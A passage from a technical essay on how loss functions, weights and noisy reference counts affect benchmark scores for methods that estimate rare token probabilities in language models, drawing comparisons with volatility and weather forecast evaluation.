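| 2 | 99% | 28 |

The heavily weighted targets are also the ones with the least certain reference probabilities.

Scores can be compared only between methods at the same γ. Parulekar and Liu divide the weighted total by the number of targets, not by the sum of the weights, so at γ = 1 an ordinary loss of 10 on a target with p = 10⁻⁹ becomes 10 billion. On the 2-layer model at α = 1.5, a rough calculation from the rarity bands suggests that raising γ from 0 to 1 increases QLD's average over targets from 1.3 times that of GA-AMLS to about five times. At α = 2, Parulekar and Liu found that the same change narrows QLD's lead, but QLD stays ahead.

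### How γ changes the best estimate to report

Parulekar and Liu's claim that the weights create no incentive to misestimate holds only when p is known, because the best report depends on γ when p is uncertain.

Suppose an estimator is unsure of p and reports x. Ignoring ε, the derivative of its weighted loss with respect to x is

p^(α−2−γ) × (x − p) × x^(−α).

The best x makes the average of this derivative zero. The factor x^(−α) is the same for every possible p, so it drops out, leaving

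x = E[p^(α−1−γ)] / E[p^(α−2−γ)].

This is the weighted mean from Gneiting's theorem, with weight p^(α−2−γ). If p is uncertain, it equals the ordinary mean only when the weight is constant, that is, when α = 2 + γ.

At α = 2, setting γ = 1 makes the harmonic mean the best report. In the earlier example, where 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ are equally likely, the best report falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹. For evenly spread targets, the best constant falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.2 × 10⁻⁹, which is below about three-quarters of them.

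If the uncertainty about ln p is normal with standard deviation s, the best value to report is e^((α−2−γ)s²) times the mean of p. The table applies this to the four settings that Parulekar and Liu plot, for an estimator that is typically within a factor of ten of the truth (s = 2.3).

| Use | α | γ | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods in general | 1.5 | 0 | 1/14 of the mean |
| Product safety oversight | 2 | 0 | the mean |
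| Stress tests of the rarest events | 2 | 1 | about 1/200 of the mean |
| Audits of catastrophic risk | 4 | 2 | the mean |

The stress-test setting therefore rewards an uncertain estimator for reporting a very low probability, which is a strange incentive in a test meant to find rare failures. The weight makes errors matter most when p turns out to be tiny, and a low estimate does best in those cases. The setting for catastrophic risk avoids this because its α and γ happen to satisfy α = 2 + γ. With other choices in the suggested ranges, the best report can be far from the mean. It is again about 1/200 of the mean with α = 3 and γ = 2, and nearly 8 million times the mean with α = 6 and γ = 1.

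Within this family, anyone who wants to put extra weight on rare targets and still have estimators output the mean must set α = 2 + γ. Raising γ then also raises the penalty for underestimates. For example, γ = 2 requires α = 4, which penalizes a tenfold underestimate about 1,750 times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

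## Allowing for noise in the reference probabilities

Every loss so far compares an estimate with p, but on the language model benchmark nobody knows p exactly. The scores use the reference probability instead, which is a naive sampling estimate. Let M be the number of reference samples and K the reference count, so the reference probability is p̃ = K/M.

By the formula for naive sampling, the relative standard error of p̃ is about 1/√(Mp). A small relative error changes ln p̃ by about the same amount, and dividing by ln 10 converts it to orders of magnitude:

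standard deviation of log₁₀ p̃ ≈ 1/(ln 10 × √(Mp)) ≈ 0.43/√(Mp).

For M = 2³², the formulas give:

| True probability p | Expected count | Relative standard error | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% | 0.21 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% | 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% | 0.002 |

Parulekar and Liu give a worst case of 0.19 instead of 0.21 because a reference probability of at least 10⁻⁹ requires a count of at least 5.

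For a given target, every method and every repeated run is scored against the same p̃. Noise in p̃ therefore looks like a systematic error that all methods share, and repeating the estimates can't reveal it.

### How the noise enters each loss

Suppose the reference is unbiased, so that p̃ would average p over many repetitions of the reference run. For a fixed estimate p̂, the Itakura–Saito loss against the reference is p̃/p̂ − ln p̃ + ln p̂ − 1. Its average is

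[p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1] + [ln p − E ln p̃].

The first bracket is the loss against the true probability. The second doesn't contain p̂, so it adds the same amount to every estimator's score and leaves the expected ranking unchanged. It is about 1/(2Mp), or 0.12 at p = 10⁻⁹. (A count of zero would make it infinite. Dropping ln p̃ from the loss avoids this without changing the difference between any two estimators.)

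Squared log error has no such protection. The average of (ln p̂ − ln p̃)² is lowest when ln p̂ equals the average of ln p̃. Write p̃ = p(1 + u), where u has mean zero and variance of about 1/(Mp). Then ln p̃ ≈ ln p + u − u²/2, which averages ln p − 1/(2Mp). The best report is therefore

p × e^(−1/(2Mp)),

which is about 11% below p at 4.3 expected occurrences and 1.2% below at 43. At p = 10⁻⁹, an estimator that is always 10% too low has a lower expected loss than one that is always right.

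Economists have the same problem with forecasts of how much an asset's price will vary, since nobody observes the true variance even afterwards. They score the forecasts against an unbiased but noisy proxy, such as the square of the day's return. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, derived the conditions under which a loss gives the same expected ranking with such a proxy as with the true variance. Apart from terms that don't involve the forecast, the losses that qualify are the Bregman losses, which include the Itakura–Saito loss. Patton assumes a continuous proxy and notes that discrete ones may need a different proof. The derivation above doesn't require continuity, so the Bregman losses also qualify for counts, though other losses might too.

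The distortion can be much larger in finance. If returns are normal and the proxy is one squared daily return, the best forecast under squared log error is 0.28 times the true variance. With a proxy built from 13 half-hourly returns, which has a relative standard error of about 39%, the best forecast is 0.91 times the true variance. The rarest language model references are close to this second case.

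Bregman losses protect against reference noise only on average. For an estimate 1,000 times too low at p = 10⁻⁹, the Itakura–Saito loss averages 992, with a standard deviation of about 480 from reference noise alone. A few such estimates can dominate a raw average, and the score then depends heavily on random error in their reference counts.

Noise also makes real differences harder to detect. Patton compared two forecasts of the variance of IBM's share price over 2,500 days, using the Itakura–Saito loss and four proxies for the true variance. The same forecast did better with all four proxies, but the difference was significant at the 5% level only with the three less noisy ones. Under squared error, which is also robust to noise, the other forecast did better, though not significantly. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) shows that two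 robust losses can give completely contradictory rankings, so robustness to noise isn't enough to decide which loss to use.

### Weights computed from a noisy reference

Weighting targets by their reference probabilities removes the protection unless the weight is constant. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) explains that a weight depending on the observed outcome shifts the best forecast toward the outcomes with the most weight.

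In the Shifted-Power Bregman family, the weight is p̃^(α−2−γ), where γ sets the extra weight on rarer targets. Leaving out the small constant ε, the best report is approximately

p × (1 + (α − 2 − γ)/(Mp)).

This objection to the weights applies even to an estimator that knows p exactly, whereas the earlier one concerned an estimator that was unsure of p. The table gives the best report when the expected number of occurrences is 4.3. We calculated it from the Poisson distribution, leaving out counts of zero where the loss or weight is undefined.

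| Loss | Best report |
|---|---|
| Any setting with α = 2 + γ, including Itakura–Saito | p |
| α = 1.5, γ = 0 | 11% below p |
| α = 2, γ = 1 | 24% below p |
| α = 1.5, γ = 1 | 36% below p |
| α = 1.5, γ = 2 | 57% below p |
| Squared relative error | 48% below p |

These shifts are small compared with the errors of current estimators, which are often off by a factor of 100 or more. They would matter for a method accurate to within a factor of two, especially if its developers tuned it on the weighted loss.

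A weight set without looking at the outcome doesn't distort the score. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Beyond the record*, where they score forecasts of record-breaking weather using thresholds set from earlier years. A language model benchmark could do the same by computing the weights from one batch of reference samples and the losses from another.

### Choosing targets by their reference

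Even with constant weights, the reference has to be unbiased for the targets in the test. Wu and Hilton kept only tokens whose reference probability fell between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which near the lower limit favors tokens that happened to occur more often than expected. A token with a true probability of 10⁻⁹ has an expected count of 4.3 but qualifies only if it occurs at least five times.

| True probability p | Chance of qualifying | Average p̃/p among those that qualify |
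|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7% | 2.5 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 43% | 1.45 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 93% | 1.05 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | nearly 100% | 1.00 |

A perfect estimator would therefore seem to underestimate the rarest targets. Lerch and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one forecaster reports the best possible prediction and another always adds 2.5 to it. Their mean squared errors are 0.67 and 6.96 over all cases, but 2.12 and 1.61 over the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, so the biased forecaster scores better on those cases.

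The effect on the language model benchmark is much smaller, because most of its references are accurate. If the true probabilities are evenly spread on a log scale and continue below the cutoff, p̃/p averages about 1.13 over targets with counts from 5 to 19, and 1.03 over the whole benchmark. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best multiplier for a perfect estimator equals the average p̃/p, so raising every estimate by 3% would account for the selection.

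The missing targets may matter more. The benchmark excludes tokens that never occurred in the reference run, including many with p well below 10⁻⁹. If a method returns 10⁻⁷ for a token whose true probability is 10⁻¹², the error will almost certainly not count against it. This favors methods that tend to overestimate, such as QLD.

Adding the tokens with zero counts would create the opposite problem if their scores were then read separately. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows this with supermarket sales that follow Poisson distributions. Items that sold nothing always look over-forecast, even when every forecast is correct, because expected sales can't be negative. Items with very high sales tend to look under-forecast. The remedy is to group items by forecast and compare each group's average forecast with its average sales.

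The same check would work for language models, provided the tokens were chosen without regard to their counts. If a method estimates a probability of 10⁻⁹ for each of 100 tokens, those tokens should occur about 430 times in total in 2³² samples. The relative standard error of that total is about 5%, compared with 48% for one token. The check can show whether the estimates are right on average within each group, but not whether the method distinguishes between tokens in the same group.

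### What happens when the rarest targets are removed

Parulekar and Liu tested the effect of reference noise by repeating their comparisons on targets with reference counts of at least 20, then at least 50. The cutoff of 20 keeps the relative standard error of the reference below about 22% and removes roughly a fifth of the targets. The cutoff of 50 keeps the error below about 14% and removes roughly a third of the targets.

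At α = 1.5 with every target weighted equally, GA-AMLS no longer beats QLD on every model. The averages below come from the published losses for each range of counts.

| Model | Method | All targets | Count at least 20 | Count at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | QLD | 67 | 45 | 37 |
| 1 layer | GA-AMLS | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 layers | QLD | 53 | 38 | 31 |
| 2 layers | GA-AMLS | 40 | 45 | 51 |
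| 4 layers | QLD | 47 | 34 | 27 |
| 4 layers | GA-AMLS | 21 | 22 | 23 |

Filtering changes which estimator wins on the 2-layer model, but noisy references are unlikely to be the reason. QLD's average loss on the removed targets with counts below 20 is 108, equivalent to overestimating all of them by a factor of about 3,000. The references are typically wrong by less than 50%, so correcting them would barely change that loss. The filter mainly removes the targets on which QLD does worst, so it tests how the ranking depends on rarity as well as on noise.

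GA-AMLS keeps its lead after both filters when rarer targets get more weight (γ = 1 or 2, still at α = 1.5). For targets with counts from 50 to 199, whose references are fairly accurate, its loss is still less than half of QLD's on all three models. Its advantage on rare events therefore doesn't depend on the least certain references, which are based on only a handful of occurrences.

Filtering has the same selection problem as the original cutoff, but to a lesser degree. If a target's expected count is exactly at the limit, the references that pass are on average about 17% too high with a limit of 20 and 11% too high with a limit of 50.

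### Measuring and reducing the noise

For GA-AMLS and QLD, the standard deviation of the log errors across targets is 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Even if every target had the worst reference noise, 0.19, the noise would account for about 10% of the variance at the bottom of that range and under 1% at the top. Parulekar and Liu are right that reference noise can't explain the differences between these methods.

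A benchmark can check this by calculating a perfect estimator's score. One way is to treat each reference probability as the truth, draw a new count from a Poisson distribution with mean K, and score the original reference against the one given by the new count. For targets evenly spread on a log scale, a perfect estimator scores about 0.015 on the Itakura–Saito loss and 0.026 on squared log error. Its scores are slightly higher on the real targets because more of them are rare. The lowest scores that Wu and Hilton report for any method, model and input distribution are 0.55 and 1.02 respectively, so their methods could have improved a lot before noise became the limit. With γ = 1, the perfect estimator's score, as a weighted average, is four to five times as high.

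Redrawing the counts for the same targets many times also shows how often noise alone would change a ranking. Unlike filtering, this leaves the mix of rare and common targets unchanged. Publishing the reference count for every target would let readers run both checks and apply their own limits.

More samples would reduce the noise only slowly. At p = 10⁻⁹, matching the 1% coefficient of variation in the reliability benchmark by Moustapha and colleagues would take 10¹³ samples, about 2,300 times as many as Wu and Hilton used. Test problems with an exact answer need no reference samples. In the earlier load example, p can be calculated directly from the normal distribution.

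If no exact answer exists, a second reference run can remove the selection bias, though the noise remains. The first run chooses the targets and sets any weights, and the second supplies the reference probabilities for scoring. Each run counts every token at once, so each pair of model and input distribution needs only one extra run for all its targets. Some targets will have a count of zero in the second run, so scoring should use the version of the Itakura–Saito loss without ln p̃.

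The reference samples should also be separate from the estimator's own samples. If the two overlap, a lucky run raises both p̂ and p̃, and the estimator looks more accurate than it is. Weather forecasters face a related problem because they must choose among several imperfect records of past weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored every forecasting system against two such records, and all four AI systems had been trained on earlier years of at least one of them. In a separate comparison of older forecasts, they found that changing the record alone could reverse the ranking.
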